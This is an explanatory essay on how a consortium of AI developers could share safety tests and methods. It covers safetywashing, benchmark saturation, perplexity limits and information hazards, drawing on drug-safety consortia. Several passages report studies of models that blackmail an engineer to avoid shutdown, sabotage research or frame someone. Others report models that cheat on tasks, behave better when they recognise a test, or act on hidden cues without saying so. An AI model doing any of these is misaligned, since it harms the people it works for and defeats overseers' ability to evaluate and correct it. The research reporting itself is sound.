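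In 2017, OpenAI and DeepMind, now direct competitors, jointly published a method that both later built into their products. Its commercial value would have been hard to foresee because the experiments involved Atari games and simulated robots. A consortium that limits itself to research with little commercial value will sometimes misjudge a project's commercial value too, so it should review its scope as projects develop.

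### Measuring how far safety scores track capability

One way to look for dual-use techniques in advance is to check whether the models that do best on safety tests are simply the most capable ones. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) gave 26 chat models twelve tests of general ability, in areas such as maths, medicine and common sense. They combined each model's results into one capability score, using the weighting that best captured how the models differed. This score accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in the results.

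Ren and colleagues then ranked the same models on safety tests and compared the rankings. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, −1 means they are reversed, and 0 means they are unrelated. The capability tests correlated with one another at 0.68 on average, and the researchers treated any correlation below 0.4 as low. In the table, a higher safety score always means a safer model.

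| What the safety test measures | Test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising right and wrong in everyday situations | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Giving answers that users prefer | Chatbot Arena | 0.62 |
| Resisting jailbreaks (prompts that get round safety training) written by people | Human Jailbreaks | −0.31 |
| Avoiding stereotypes when the facts are missing | BBQ Ambiguous | −0.37 |
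| Not just repeating the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge that could help with biological weapons | WMDP | −0.88 |

"Safetywashing: Do AI Safety Benchmarks Actually Measure Safety Progress?" found that around half of the safety benchmarks it examined were closely tied to general capability. A company could therefore train a larger model, watch its scores on these benchmarks go up and advertise the result as progress on safety, which the paper calls safetywashing.

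The scoring formula can matter as much as the research topic. Ren and colleagues studied how well models' confidence matches their accuracy. The Brier score, a common measure of this, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy because it also rewards correct answers. A measure of only the gap between confidence and accuracy had a correlation of 0.20 with accuracy.

Newer studies partly confirm these results. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) ran 56 benchmarks on 53 models and set aside eight that couldn't rank the models reliably. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more strongly related to capability than to each other, although more capable models did worse on privacy and unsafe behaviour. Accuracy on BBQ, a popular bias test, was more closely related to reasoning ability than to other bias tests. One BBQ question states that Maria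 and John often go to the gym together, then asks who is strong. The right answer is that this can't be determined from the text, and a model can miss it because of prejudice or poor reasoning.

Capability and safety are less consistently related for AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared up to 22 models on tests of knowledge and safety. More knowledgeable models tended to complete more customer service tasks (correlation 0.60) but were worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44). Knowledge had almost no relation to resisting jailbreaks (0.08). With about 40 models, the last two figures changed to −0.16 and 0.34, so they are probably too unstable to guide a consortium's decisions. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) mentions several benchmarks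 on which more capable models were easier to attack or misbehaved more.

Wang and colleagues found that models from different companies could have similar knowledge scores but quite different safety scores. They couldn't establish the cause, but differences in safety training are a likely explanation. If so, developers can learn safety training methods from each other that do more than make models more capable.

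### What a correlation shows about a method

These studies compare finished models, so they don't show what happens when a developer applies a safety method to one of them. The richest companies may build the most capable models and also spend the most on safety. Capability and safety scores would then rise together even if the safety work did not improve capability.

A low or negative correlation doesn't prove that a method has no commercial value, either. In Ren and colleagues' study, more capable models were more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear. A training method that fixed this would still be valuable to a company selling legal or medical advice.

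Capability tests can be misleading about whether safety research would improve a rival's product. Contractors who compared answers to real customers' requests strongly preferred the version of GPT-3 trained with RLHF, even though the training at first lowered its scores on several public tests, including reading and translation. Researchers call this kind of drop an alignment tax, and Ouyang and colleagues later removed most of it. Someone who looked only at the early scores could have concluded that RLHF made the model slightly worse and that a rival would gain little from it.

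A consortium could measure spillover more directly by trying a method on a model that anyone can download. It would measure the model's dangerous behaviour and general ability before and after training with the method, and have users compare answers from the two versions blind. A large gain in users' preference would suggest that the method has high commercial value. The company that owns the method could run the experiment itself or let the neutral intermediary run it in confidence. The other members would see the results before anyone decides whether to share the method. The main weakness is that a method may affect a small public model and a much larger private one differently.

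### Sorting research by what a rival could gain

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) considers what a competitor could gain from joint work and sets out four risks. It is about countries, especially the United States and China, so the last column of the table is an inference about how far each risk applies to companies.

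| Risk of cooperating | Example between countries | Does it apply to companies? |
|---|---|---|
| It advances the most capable AI in general | Safety research gives AI systems new dangerous abilities | Yes, but mainly as a risk to the public, since the companies may welcome the advance |
| It helps a rival catch up | The leading country loses its advantage | Yes, very directly, because the leader can lose sales as well as its lead |
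| It exposes other sensitive information | Joint research on cyberattacks reveals weak points in a power grid | Partly, with trade secrets and customers' data as the main concern |
| It gives a rival a chance to do harm | A rival hides a backdoor in shared software | Less, because companies can sue each other, though a tester could copy a model's outputs to train its own |

Bucknall and colleagues applied these criteria to four kinds of work. They saw the least risk in shared protocols, which mostly consist of what everyone already knows, and in ways of verifying claims about AI systems, such as how much computing power a company used for training. They considered shared infrastructure and evaluations somewhat riskier, but rated no risk above "moderate".

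They didn't rate interpretability (research into how a model works inside), training methods or safeguards against misuse. The ratings below are therefore inferred from their criteria and the evidence on RLHF, and depend most on whether the work helps a rival catch up.

| Research | Commercial spillover | Main reason | Exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident data | Low | A report can describe a failure without explaining how the company trained the model | Incidents that reveal an unreleased product |
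| Evaluations | Low | A test measures a model without improving it | Techniques for getting the best performance out of a model |
| Safeguards against misuse | Middle | A better filter doesn't make a model more intelligent, but it can make the product more pleasant to use and easier to sell | Lists of known attacks |
| Interpretability | Middle, but very uncertain | A tool that finds the cause of deception might also find the cause of ordinary mistakes | Tools that can only detect a problem |
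| Training methods | High | The method goes straight into the product | Methods that only remove dangerous knowledge |

The exception for evaluations is important because testers often try to get a model's best performance so that they don't underestimate the danger. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step". This helps evaluators see what a model can do, but it also improved performance on many ordinary tasks, and some developers have built the instruction into their products. A consortium could share the test questions and scoring rules and let each member use its own techniques for getting good performance. But a company that has poor techniques, or doesn't try very hard, would make its model look safer than it is.

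Safeguards belong in the middle because improving them can also make a product more attractive to customers. Desai and colleagues found that models that refuse more dangerous requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. This annoys customers, so a filter that blocked only the dangerous requests would be a real commercial advantage. A list of past successful jailbreaks would be easier to share, though it could also help attackers.

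The rating for interpretability is little more than a guess. Ren and colleagues left the field out of their study because it had no well-established benchmarks, and no one seems to have measured well how much interpretability helps ordinary product development. Members could start with tools that detect deception and keep private what they learn about improving their own models.

Incident reports are easier to share without helping rivals improve their products. Bucknall and colleagues suggest agreeing on what counts as an incident and what information to share with whom. A standard form could record what the model did, what tools it had and how the company noticed the incident, but leave out the training data and the launch date.

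### Companies publish some of these methods anyway

Companies publish valuable safety methods even though rivals can use them to improve their products. OpenAI described its RLHF training in enough detail for others to follow. In December 2024 it explained how it teaches models the text of its safety rules and trains them to reason about those rules before answering. It reported that this made the models harder to jailbreak and less likely to refuse harmless requests. Meta has offered Llama Guard, a model that flags dangerous requests and answers, as a free download since 2023. Google DeepMind released a large set of interpretability tools for its Gemma models in 2024.

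*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic in May 2026, gives a particularly detailed account of how the company reduced serious misbehaviour by Claude. In tests using fictional scenarios, earlier models had sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. The researchers first trained a model on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which an AI resisted the temptation, but this reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 percent. When they rewrote the examples so that the AI also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 percent.

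They then trained the model on examples less like the test, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave advice. This worked about as well as the best training on test-like scenarios but used about one twenty-eighth as much text, and the model also did better on a separate, broader assessment. The result depended on having Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution more closely. Without that step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19 percent.

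A rival could learn a lot from this research, including which expensive experiments not to repeat. Kutasov and colleagues hoped that other developers would apply similar techniques. The methods also have commercial value, because businesses are reluctant to give an AI agent access to their email if it might blackmail staff.

These publications show that high spillover doesn't prevent sharing, but they don't show that companies would agree in advance to share whatever they discover. A company that publishes voluntarily can choose what to publish and when. Anthropic had used these techniques in every new Claude model since Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, so it had about six months' head start before publishing the details. A company can also publish one method to attract researchers or improve its reputation while keeping a better one secret, and outsiders see only what it releases. The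 reports that Google DeepMind had tightened its publication rules suggest that companies do make such choices.

A consortium could also test safety methods that companies have already published. Kutasov and colleagues warned that their methods might work differently on another company's models and called for other laboratories to repeat the work. Each member could try a published method on its own models and report whether it reduced the dangerous behaviour, much as the PSTC's members rerun one another's tests. This would put little of the method's commercial value at risk, because its owner has already made it public.

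### What members could agree to share

Like the PSTC, AI developers could share only tests. They might share an evaluation for blackmail while keeping their methods for preventing it private. A better method would still give a company an advantage over its rivals, so companies would have a reason to keep looking for one.

A company that has the test but no good remedy may just train its model to pass. Anthropic came close to doing this when it trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios resembling its blackmail test. The model's blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but in situations unlike its training, it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on broader material. The neutral intermediary should therefore withhold some test cases that are quite different from the shared ones.

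Members could also share their remedies after a delay. Since a lead in AI often lasts only a few months, a delay of about six months would protect much of a method's commercial value. The delay should begin when a company first uses the method in a model it sells. Otherwise, the company could postpone sharing indefinitely by calling the method unfinished. During the delay, however, other companies' customers would go without the protection. For a danger that could kill many people, members should probably agree to share the remedy at once and compensate its owner, perhaps with lower fees.

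The most cautious option is to share only methods that every member already has. Each company would tell the intermediary in confidence what it uses, and the intermediary would publish the methods they all use. No member would catch up with another by reading the list, but smaller developers could learn from it and auditors could use it as a minimum standard. The list would still reveal a little, because a company that reported a method and didn't find it there would know that at least one rival didn't have it.

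Excluding profitable training methods from a consortium may reduce safety less than it seems. Ouyang and colleagues argued that developers might not adopt a safety method that makes their models much worse at other tasks. By the same reasoning, a method that improves the product will tend to spread without a consortium, as RLHF did, because competitors have a commercial reason to copy it or develop their own version. A consortium can do more good with work that makes models safer but doesn't help to sell them, such as testing for rare and dangerous behaviour that most customers will never see.

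## Keeping shared tests valid while AI models change

A shared test for dangerous behaviour is useful only while its results remain valid. Drug companies rarely worry about this because human kidneys don't change, so a marker of kidney injury that takes years to establish can be used for decades. AI developers replace their models within months, so a test may be out of date by the time its users agree on it. A model may also recognise a test and behave better than it would with a real user, whereas testing doesn't change which proteins an injured kidney leaks.

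The FDA qualified the PSTC's first score for human trials in October 2018, 151 months after the consortium was founded in March 2006. Some of that time went into setting up the consortium and earlier work on rats, but its liver marker also took more than ten years. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). At that pace, a company would release about 60 models in 151 months.

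### How quickly AI tests wear out

A benchmark, or standard set of test questions, is saturated when the best models' scores are too close together, and too near the maximum, to show which model is better. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects, came out in 2020, when GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent. GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent in 2023, and the top score rose only about four points over the next two years. Understanding AI, a newsletter, points out that around 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly can't score much above 93 percent. Companies have since stopped reporting MMLU results.

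Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 benchmarks to find out how common this is. They took the gap between the best score and the fifth-best and divided it by the uncertainty in that gap. If the result is R, their saturation index is

e^(−R²).

The index is close to 1 when the gap is small enough to be due to chance. Akhtar and colleagues counted a benchmark as highly saturated at 0.7 or above, and 29 of the 60 qualified. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9 percent were saturated, compared with 54.5 percent of those more than five years old. That trend was not statistically significant. But when they analysed many properties of the benchmarks together, age and number of questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation, with older and smaller benchmarks tending to be more saturated.

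"Nearly half" is a rough figure because it depends on the formula for uncertainty. Akhtar and colleagues treated each benchmark as if it had only the square root of its number of questions, so that a few enormous benchmarks wouldn't distort the comparison. Suppose a benchmark has 400 questions, the best model scores 90 percent and the fifth-best scores 86 percent. Their method gives an index of 0.86, which counts as highly saturated. The usual formula gives 0.05, which doesn't. When they tried the usual formula, the ranking of the benchmarks hardly changed, but only 18 percent stayed in the same category. Most of the others moved to a neighbouring one.

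How much saturation matters for a safety test depends on what the test measures. If every model refuses every dangerous request, developers can't use the test to rank them, but they can still use it to catch a new model that refuses less often. If every model correctly answers nearly all the questions in a test of knowledge about biological weapons, developers can no longer use the test to show that any of them is safe. A developer that wants to claim its model lacks the dangerous knowledge will need a harder test.

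A test's scores can also lose their original meaning while still separating good models from bad ones. The makers of a benchmark about Taiwan chose questions to be moderately hard for the models available on 24 August 2026. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026) reports that by mid-October, 22 of the 108 models on its public ranking had scored above the intended range, and the best had reached 91.6 percent. The benchmark had stopped being moderately hard for the best models after about six weeks, but it remained useful for ranking because scores still ranged from 0 to 91.6 percent.

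METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, had a similar problem. It rates a task's difficulty by how long a human expert would need to do it. Cotra, who works there, wrote in March 2026 that Opus 4.6 could complete about half of the software tasks that would take an expert 12 hours. But METR had so few tasks hard enough for the model that the true length could have been anywhere from 5.3 to 66 hours.

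By November METR had added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In its own account of the new results, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR warns that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

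The original METR chart showed the length of task that the best models could complete doubling every four months. If that continues, a test whose hardest tasks are about five times as long as today's models can complete will last nine months. A test meant to last 24 months needs tasks 64 times as long. Starting from 12 hours, that means 768-hour tasks, each of which would take an expert more than four months of full-time work. A consortium could hardly pay many experts to do such tasks just to find out how long they take, and Cotra noted that METR already has to guess the times for many of its long tasks. Developers can therefore make a test last longer by making it harder, but they will know less precisely what a score means.

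Progress may also be speeding up. Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text, a stage called pretraining. They measure how well it predicts by its perplexity on text it hasn't seen. A perplexity of ten means the model does about as well as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. The pretraining loss is the logarithm of perplexity, and lower is better.

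OpenAI has published this figure for 13 of its models. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that it fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times faster. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026), suggested in *gw's Shortform* that the fall sped up because OpenAI had struggled with pretraining for two years and was releasing the accumulated improvements all at once. If so, the faster pace may not last.

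Other measures don't show the same jump. Epoch AI (2026) reports that the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that neither this index nor METR's own has broken from its trend. METR tentatively attributes the discrepancy to differences in how much models gain from writing longer answers. A group planning a shared test would be sensible to assume the shorter lifetime, because a test that lasts longer than expected does no harm.

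### How much of a test's life is usable

A simple calculation shows why slow validation is so much worse for AI. Suppose a test takes V months to validate and stays informative for L months, counting both from the day validation starts. The share of its life in which people can actually rely on it is

1 − V/L.

The AI figures below are illustrative. For the kidney, V is the PSTC's 151 months and L is 105 years, the age of the standard blood tests in 2010.

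| Test | Months to validate (V) | Months informative (L) | Usable share | Usable months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney marker | 151 | 1,260 | 88% | 1,109 |
| AI test with slow validation | 18 | 24 | 25% | 6 |
| AI test with fast validation | 3 | 9 | 67% | 6 |

A test that took 151 months to validate but stayed valid for only 24 would never be usable. Even if validation took only 18 months, Anthropic could release seven more models at its early 2026 pace before the test was ready.

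Both AI tests are usable for six months, although their usable shares are very different. A consortium that always wants one valid test therefore has to finish a new one every six months. If validation is slow, it must have three tests in progress at any time, whereas fast validation requires one in progress only half the time and gives its scientists far less to do. A consortium with slow validation also has to predict what models will be able to do 18 months ahead, and it will sometimes be wrong.

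Real tests become less informative gradually, but the formula treats a test as informative until a certain day and useless afterwards. V and L can also affect each other. If a group hurries, it may miss wrong answers or an easy way to cheat, and then the test won't last as long as planned.

### Models that recognise a test

Making tests faster doesn't help if a model behaves differently because it has noticed it is being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well models can tell tests from real use. They collected 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use, including ordinary chats and programming sessions. Twelve models read the transcripts and answered up to five yes-or-no questions about where each one came from.

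When given a random test and a random real conversation, the models rated the test as more test-like 76 to 89 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The newest model did best within each of the OpenAI, Google and Anthropic families. The results depended somewhat on which questions were used, since a set that worked well for one model could work badly for another, and on which model had taken part in the real conversations. Every model that judged the conversations rated those with Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use.

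The researchers asked the models to look for tests, so the study can't show whether models do so unprompted or act on what they notice. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) suggests that models' internal activity differs between test prompts and real ones even when nobody asks them to look for tests. In all six models it examined, a simple statistical tool could use this activity to separate the two kinds of prompt moderately well.

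Anthropic has looked for signs that recognising a test affects what its models do. Researchers used tools for reading a model's internal activity to examine transcripts of safety tests, and a judge scored how far the model had treated the situation as a test and let that influence a real choice. Claude Mythos 5.2 scored high enough to count in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. But the company didn't report how much the behaviour changed or in which direction, as cheema (2026) complained in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. A model that noticed a test but acted as it would have anyway would be much less worrying.

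In November 2026, peralice measured the change directly in a small experiment, reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026). Models were given a programming task on which they tended to cheat, with or without an added line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated 34 percent of the time without the line and 7 percent with it. The previous version, Fable 5.1, hardly changed, going from 57 to 53 percent. The experiment took a couple of days and used one task, so the exact figures may not hold up. Four days earlier, the same researcher had written that models often go on cheating when it is obvious that they are in a test. This was true of the models available then but wrong about Fable 5.2, which was released the following week.

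Models don't always mention what influenced their behavior. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes METR's report on GPT-5, in which the testers hid false labels in some tasks. GPT-5 refused more often when a label said the task tested dangerous hacking ability or the testers wanted a refusal, but its final answers rarely mentioned the label. A tester who read only the answers would have thought the model was simply cautious.

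However, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are in a test. It also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give an opinion on a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. The effect of recognising a test therefore probably varies widely between models, and a consortium would have to measure it for each one. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), produced for the UK AI Security Institute, found that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

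### The dispute over a common yardstick

Tests would not need constant replacement if they used a measure that stayed valid as models changed. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity. He proposed that developers adopt "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements, and cross each limit only after reaching a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

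Perplexity has some advantages as a shared measure for changing models. Lorica (2026) pointed out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that it has stayed useful for measuring progress while many benchmarks became obsolete. Developers can also measure it before a model has learned to follow instructions.

On 4 December Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's figures and offered to work on shared measures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), he called the loss an excellent research tool but listed three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. The loss does not reflect anything a model learns after pretraining, when developers use reinforcement learning to teach it to solve problems and write code. GPT-4o and o1 had nearly the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a general measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but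 scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on the loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. These figures appear in a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026).

Kaplan also thought the measure was easy to game, since a developer could change its training to make the loss look worse without making the model less capable. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It would assign zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity on ordinary English would be infinite, although it could still be very capable. An auditor would notice that trick, but might have trouble with a company that had a plausible technical reason for training its model in an unusual way. Larsen and colleagues thought auditors would have to read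 the training code and data, and perhaps train the model further to bring out abilities the company had hidden.

Kaplan's third objection was that limiting pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that behave in unintended ways. He suggested also tracking how capable a model is after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

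Pachocki had already acknowledged several weaknesses, including the difficulty of comparing companies. OpenAI measured its models on its own private code, so Anthropic can't run the same test. Larsen and colleagues thought an outside body could fairly easily put together a common set of texts, and they supported the proposal despite its gaps. In a consortium, a neutral intermediary could put together these texts. It would also be better than the companies at choosing which measure to use, because each company can probably work out which limit it would reach first.

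Perplexity stays valid as models change because it measures something very general, but for the same reason it can't show whether a model will help make a weapon or deceive a user. A consortium could use it to compare models over several years, but it would still need to keep replacing its tests for particular dangers.

### Validating the procedure and setting expiry dates

A consortium could validate the procedure for making tests, then accept each new test made that way after a short check. Regulators treat seasonal flu vaccines roughly this way. Manufacturers change the strains in most years, but the FDA doesn't require a full set of new clinical trials each time because the manufacturing process stays the same.

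For an AI test, the procedure might require biologists to write the questions and other biologists to answer them without seeing the answer key. The intermediary would drop any question they disagreed on, and two member companies would run the rest on their own models. To find out whether the procedure works, the members could use it to make several tests and try them on models deliberately trained to have a known fault, much as the PSTC gives rats a chemical known to injure an organ. Researchers have already made such models. According to *A Calibrated Instrument*, Hua and colleagues trained one in 2025 to behave differently whenever it recognised a test.

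If the short check takes one month and each test lasts nine, the test is usable for 89 percent of its life. By the same formula, if the members need 18 months to validate the procedure and it stays sound for five years, it is usable for 70 percent of that time. This is much better than they could do by spending 18 months validating each test separately.

The drawback is that nobody examines each test as thoroughly. A good procedure will sometimes produce a bad test, just as a correctly made flu vaccine can be a poor match for that winter's virus. Faults that researchers deliberately put into a model may also be easier to find than those that develop by accident. The intermediary could limit these problems by picking a few tests at random for full validation. It should also recheck the procedure whenever companies substantially change how they train models.

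Every accepted test should also have an expiry date, after which companies can no longer cite it as evidence unless the intermediary has renewed it. Akhtar and colleagues recommend that a benchmark's makers decide at the start when to revise or retire it. The Taiwanese benchmark's makers usefully state which month's models their claims about difficulty refer to. They also publish each question's difficulty, so that someone can later choose a harder selection without writing a new test.

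A fixed expiry date is easy to enforce, but it will retire some tests that still work and keep others that don't. Tying expiry to events would be more accurate. For example, a test of dangerous knowledge could lapse once any model scores above 85 percent. But developers might argue about whether the event had happened, and a company that expected to do badly could delay its release until the test lapsed. The intermediary can reduce this problem by having the next test ready before the current one lapses.

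Replacing tests also makes it harder to see whether models are getting safer. If the rate of dangerous answers falls from 8 percent on the old test to 4 percent on the new one, the models may have improved or the test may be easier. Exam boards deal with this by repeating some questions from one year to the next. A consortium could do the same, although developers will have had the longest to train on the repeated questions. Running both tests on older models that many people still use would also help. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (2026) counts a model's lifespan as the time its use stays above half its peak, which would be a reasonable cut-off for dropping a model from these comparisons.

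### Secret questions and AI test writers

The neutral intermediary can withhold some questions so that companies don't train on them, but this seems to help less than expected in keeping a test useful. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between private and public benchmarks, though only four of the benchmarks they studied were private. A model can still become capable enough to answer questions it was never trained on.

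Secret questions can still expose a company that trained its model to pass the public part, but they run out. When the intermediary tests a model on the company's own computers, the company can record the questions, so the intermediary should assume that each one stays secret only until its first use. Suppose it divides 1,000 questions into ten sets of 100 and uses one set per test. A score of 90 percent would have a margin of error of about 2 points either way on all 1,000 questions, but about 6 points on a set of 100, which could hide a real difference between two models.

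Keeping questions secret also means that fewer people can check them for mistakes. Outside researchers could find the errors in MMLU because its questions were public. Unless the questions would help someone cause harm, the intermediary could publish each set after using it, so that people could find mistakes and correct the results.

AI could help write the many new questions needed to keep shared tests valid. It can already write many versions of a task, check that the software runs and look for answers that don't fit the question. It seems much worse at deciding what to test. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff didn't consider any of them useful, according to Newsroom America. That result may soon be out of date too, but for now people need to choose which danger to test and what kind of task to use before AI writes the variations.

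The main risk to reliability is that the AI writing the test may have the same blind spots as the model taking it. If both miss a way of misusing a chemical, the test won't cover it and the model will pass. Members may also object to a rival's model writing tests they have to pass. The intermediary could use models from several companies and have people check a random sample. Li and colleagues found that models were not much more likely to judge transcripts to be real use when they came from their own family. This is mildly reassuring, but judging transcripts is a different task from writing or marking a test.

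### Reducing the effect of recognition

None of this stops a model from recognising a test, and it may make recognition easier. Tests produced by the same procedure tend to resemble one another, and future models may learn the pattern. Before accepting a test, the intermediary could mix it with transcripts of real use and ask several models to pick it out, as Li and colleagues did. It would send back any test that was too easy to spot. Building tests from real users' requests, with personal details removed, would make them more realistic, but such requests seldom involve the rare and dangerous situations that matter most, so somebody would still have to invent those.

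The intermediary could also run some tasks twice, once with a line announcing a test and once without, and report both results. A large difference, like Fable 5.2's, would give readers reason not to trust the ordinary score. A small difference is harder to interpret, because the model may have recognised the test both times. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) proves that ordinary test scores alone can't show how much a model's behaviour differs between tests and real use. A model that gives dangerous answers in 2 percent of tests could give them to real users 2 percent of the time, or 20 percent.

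Researchers with access to a model's internal workings can also try to adjust them so that the model behaves normally in tests. Hua and colleagues adjusted the internal activity of the model they had trained, and it then behaved in tests as it did with real users. But they knew what they were looking for, and adjusting an ordinary model might change more than its recognition of tests. A company would also have to give the intermediary access to its most valuable property, or make the adjustment itself and ask the others to trust the result.

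Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outside evaluators should have the same access as employees, partly because models can recognize tests and partly because some dangers arise long before release. Apollo would benefit from this change because it is trying to become such an evaluator. An evaluator inside the company could compare a model's test results with records of how it behaved when employees used it, which may be the best available check on a model that notices tests. A consortium that adopted this approach would have to trust one outsider with the secrets of several competitors.

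When nobody can make such a comparison, the intermediary should limit what companies may claim from a test. *The Evaluation Differential* recommends this limit, which resembles the context of use that the FDA attaches to a biomarker. A company could say that its model refused 98 percent of dangerous requests under the test's conditions, but could not cite that result as proof that the model would refuse such requests from the public.

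## Sharing results that could help someone cause harm

Readers can't judge a test result without knowing how the testers got it, but a full account of the tests for some dangerous abilities would help someone cause harm. Drug safety consortia rarely face this problem. When the FDA qualifies a marker such as GLDH, it publishes the decision, and any company may use the marker. A joint AI safety venture would sometimes produce results it couldn't safely publish, such as a working way to make a model help with an attack or a detailed record of what a model knows about weapons.

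### Three kinds of information hazard

In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) defined an information hazard as a risk arising from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. Three of the many types he listed are especially relevant to AI safety research.

A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the exact prompts that get a model past its safeguards. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that a skilled person can develop alone, and sometimes that person only needs to know that something is possible. For example, a report that leaves out every prompt could still create an idea hazard by revealing that a certain way of disguising requests works on most models.

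An attention hazard comes from pointing people towards something already public. Somebody who wants to do damage has many methods to choose from and doesn't know which is the most promising. If the leading developers announce which kind of misuse they find hardest to prevent, they narrow that person's search. Bostrom noted that the better defenders are at identifying their greatest weaknesses, the more useful their findings may be to an attacker. He also warned that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea can draw attention to it.

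Deleting the details from a report therefore reduces the data hazard but may leave the other two. A consortium would have to decide case by case whether even a summary is too dangerous to share. Usually it won't be, since most safety findings are about ordinary failures, such as models inventing facts or flattering users.

### The drug company that ran its model in reverse

Drug safety research can also help someone cause harm. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company, had software that designs new drug molecules and normally avoids any that it predicts will be toxic. A Swiss government laboratory in Spiez, which works on protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, invited the company to speak at a 2021 conference about how such software could be misused. To prepare, the company's researchers made the software favour toxicity instead.

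In less than six hours, a company's drug-discovery software proposed 40,000 molecules that met the researchers' threshold. Some were known chemical weapons that weren't in the training data, and others were new molecules that the software predicted would be even more toxic. *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, by the company's chief executive, Sean Ekins, reproduces part of the 2022 article in which he, Fabio Urbina and two co-authors reported this.

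Nobody made or tested any of the molecules. The 2026 review *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* points out that the experiment showed how easily someone can redirect such software, but didn't show that the new molecules are toxic.

A drug safety consortium's results could also help someone cause harm. The eTOX companies wanted a tool that predicts toxicity, and in principle somebody could use such a tool to look for toxic compounds instead of avoiding them. The project restricted access to protect its members' secrets, which may also have reduced this danger.

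Drug and AI safety results differ in degree, and much of the difference is in what a reader still has to do to cause harm. Someone with a list of predicted poisons has to work out how to make one, buy the ingredients, produce enough of it and find a way to use it. *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk* (Campbell, Herington and White, 2026) describes these steps as a chain of barriers. A layperson would struggle with most of them, while a government could overcome them all and probably wouldn't need anyone else's data.

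Anyone with an account may be able to immediately use a technique that bypasses a model's safeguards. A user who only gets chemistry advice this way still faces most of the physical barriers to causing harm, whereas an AI agent made to break into computers does much of the remaining work itself. However, a developer can often block a known technique within days, while nobody can change a molecule to make it less toxic.

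The researchers withheld details of their method from readers but let the journal's reviewers see them. According to Ekins, the Spiez laboratory approved the text before they submitted it, and the editor and reviewers then made further cuts to text the researchers had already censored. Publication took five months, and the paper then came out by accident before anyone had told the researchers.

The article led to invitations from the White House, a call from the FBI and newspaper coverage around the world. The publicity helped warn other companies that design drugs with AI, few of which had publicly discussed the danger, but it also drew the attention of anyone who might want to copy the experiment. Ekins still asks whether the article should have been published. He recommends that researchers weigh the benefits and risks before they start such work, because deleting the molecules afterward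 does not erase what they have learned.

### What drug companies' confidentiality tools protect

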